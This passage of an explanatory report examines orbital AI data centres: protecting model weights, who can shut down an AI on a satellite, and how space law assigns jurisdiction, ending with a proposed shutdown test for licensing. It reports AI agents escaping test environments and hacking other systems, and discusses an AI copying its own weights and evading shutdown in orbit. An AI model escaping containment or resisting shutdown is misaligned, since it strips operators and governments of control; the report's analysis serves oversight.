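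A company therefore has to choose between protecting the model's weights from theft and protecting them from loss. If it keeps a copy on Earth, losing a satellite only interrupts service, but the company gives up much of the protection against theft. With no copy on Earth, the model's survival would depend on the satellites.

### Copying by the AI itself

An AI system could also copy its own weights from a data centre to another computer, without a human thief. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. There appears to be no public report of an AI copying itself to or from a satellite.

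Orbit offers less protection against this than against theft by people. Most of the advantage that Forethought describes comes from keeping people away from the hardware, but an AI on the satellite already runs on that hardware. Its operators can't close the outgoing link, because the satellite's purpose is to send answers to users.

A satellite has only a few links, and its operator controls the equipment at the other end of most of them. This makes it easier than in a data centre on Earth to limit what the satellite sends and to notice unusual traffic. As with a runtime monitor, the limits have to be somewhere that the AI can't change them, so they would be worth little if the operator also let the same AI manage the control centre.

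A copy of an AI in orbit would still depend on people, even though they can't touch it. It would need power from a satellite whose flight software the operator controls, and it would need the operator's network to reach anyone.

### Who can shut down an orbital AI

Orbital AI systems "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected", according to JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a commentary on a legal news site. Whether that is true depends a great deal on who wants to shut the system down:

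| Who wants to stop the AI | What they can do | What could get in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The satellite's operator | Stop the program or cut power to the AI's computers | A fault in the satellite, jamming, or an intruder in the control centre |
| The model's owner, if it is another company | Withdraw the model or ask the operator to stop it | The operator controls the power |
| The government that licenses the operator | Order the operator to act, or take over its control centre | Slow legal procedures, or an operator that resists |
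| Another government | Close ground stations on its territory and penalise the company's local business | Traffic can reach Earth in other countries |

The claim is wrong for the operator in ordinary conditions. Starmind's operators could normally send an authenticated command by laser at any time, with a radio link as backup. Cutting power to the AI would leave the flight software running, though the satellite might then need a heater to replace the warmth from the AI hardware.

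Some satellites will fail to respond to commands. In its March filing, SpaceX said it had over 10,000 satellites in orbit and only one was inactive. If the same proportion applied to Starmind, about 100 of its million satellites would be inactive at any time. But an inactive satellite is probably not running an AI. A satellite that keeps working but ignores commands, as Galaxy 15 did, would be a harder problem, and SpaceX's figure doesn't show how often that happens.

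Even then, the operator could cut the satellite off. According to the FCC notice, Starmind's traffic is meant to travel by laser to SpaceX's Starlink satellites and from there to authorised ground stations. If the operator blocked the faulty satellite's connections to the rest of the network, its AI could keep computing but would have no users. The satellite would remain a collision hazard, and at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres it could stay in orbit for centuries.

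Constant contact also makes a much shorter command-loss timer practical. A data centre that has lost contact can't serve anyone, so little would be lost if its software switched off the AI after an hour without a command. An hour of jamming would trigger a shutdown, but the jamming would already have interrupted the service. Operators could restart the AI with an authenticated command once contact returned.

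Governments have less direct control. Under its licence, SpaceX must immediately suspend radio transmissions that cause documented harmful interference, CircleID reports. It must also report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed, how many communicated with Earth and how many it has removed from operation, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). None of the conditions in these accounts concerns what the AI does or requires SpaceX to show that it can stop the AI.

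The duty to stop transmitting could make the AI harder to control. The international Radio Regulations cover only frequencies below 3,000 gigahertz, and laser light is far above that. The licence permits radio only for backup and emergency contact with the satellites, and SpaceX can't claim protection from other operators' interference. An order to silence a Starmind satellite's radio would therefore cut off its operators' backup route for commands, while the satellite's AI kept serving users by laser.

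JURIST's claim is most convincing when the operator refuses to cooperate. Police can enter a data centre on Earth and cut the power, but they can't do that in orbit. They can still enter the control centre, though they would need people who know how to command the satellites. Even that might not work if the operator had moved its control centre abroad or an intruder had changed the keys.

Control could be highly concentrated. SpaceX launches its own satellites and now owns the AI company xAI, and Forethought sees SpaceX's Starship rocket as the only near-term route to large-scale orbital computing. If xAI's models ran on Starmind, one company would control the models, the satellites and most of the ground segment. If a different company owned the models, it would at least have a reason to check that the shutdown works. According to Tokos, Anthropic has expressed interest in orbital data centres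 through a partnership with SpaceX, and Google has been in talks with SpaceX.

### Responsibility and jurisdiction in space law

The basic rules come from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have joined. Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. Companies' activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in space.

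Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty determines which government must supervise a company's activities in space and answer to other countries for them. Article VIII determines which country has jurisdiction over a satellite. If SpaceX operates Starmind from the United States and the satellites are on the American registry, the United States has both the responsibility and the jurisdiction. China has both for the Three-Body satellites on its registry. Countries gain no jurisdiction over a satellite when it passes over them, because the treaty bars any state from claiming sovereignty over outer space.

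Responsibility for supervision is less clear if a company in one country runs its model on a satellite registered in a second and controlled from a third. Article VIII would still give jurisdiction over the satellite to the state of registry. But Article VI doesn't define the "appropriate" state, so more than one government could reasonably claim that role or try to avoid it. JURIST assigns the duty of supervision to the "Launching State", but the treaty uses that idea to determine who pays for damage.

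### A gap in the law or a problem of enforcement

JURIST says orbital data centres are entering a "legal vacuum". It accepts that the United States keeps jurisdiction over SpaceX's hardware and that privacy laws in India and Europe still apply to their residents' data. But it argues that a foreign court can't seize a satellite and that the United States has no treaty duty to enforce another country's privacy law.

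This is mainly a problem of enforcement, and most of it already exists on Earth, where a French court can't seize a server in Texas. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU even if the computers are elsewhere, and European regulators enforce it by fining those companies or issuing orders against them. A company that moves its server from Texas to orbit keeps its European offices, customers and revenue, so regulators can still act against it. This method works badly against a company that has none of these, whether its servers are on the ground or in orbit.

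LaRivee and Petit argue that the treaty covers objects that countries launch, but "space data is not launched", so no legal framework governs who owns it or how companies use it. The treaty indeed doesn't mention data, or model weights that an operator sends up after launch, but national law still applies. The weights would run on a computer that remains under the jurisdiction of the state of registry, and contracts, trade-secret law and privacy law would bind the companies involved. LaRivee and Petit are more convincing when they point out that international bodies such as the ITU are not yet working on rules for data in space.

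The clearest gap in the treaty is that it doesn't specify whether "continuing supervision" covers only the satellite's movements and radio signals or also the computing on board. In the United States, the FCC handles radio licences and the Federal Aviation Administration handles launches, and Tokos criticises the lack of coordination between agencies. Smith reports that in its Starmind decision, the FCC declined to consider effects on astronomy and the environment because they were outside its jurisdiction. An agency with such a narrow view of its role seems unlikely to supervise AI models. A country could also attract operators by supervising them lightly, as some countries do with merchant ships, while remaining the legally responsible state.

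JURIST proposes inspecting satellites with monitoring software built into the hardware, which would provide cryptographic proof that the satellite complies with laws on Earth. Designers would have to install the software before launch and keep it out of the AI's and the operator's control. Its record, like any tamper-evident log, could still be incomplete. JURIST also proposes that the United Nations reserve some orbits as an "International Data Commons". This might widen access to orbital computing, but it would not give anyone another way to stop a computer.

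A government could require an operator to pass a shutdown test before licensing it to serve the public. The operator would cut power to the AI's computers on a sample of satellites while inspectors watched from the control centre, and would have to show that the satellites stayed under control and that the AI did not restart by itself. This would need no new treaty, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already obliges governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space.
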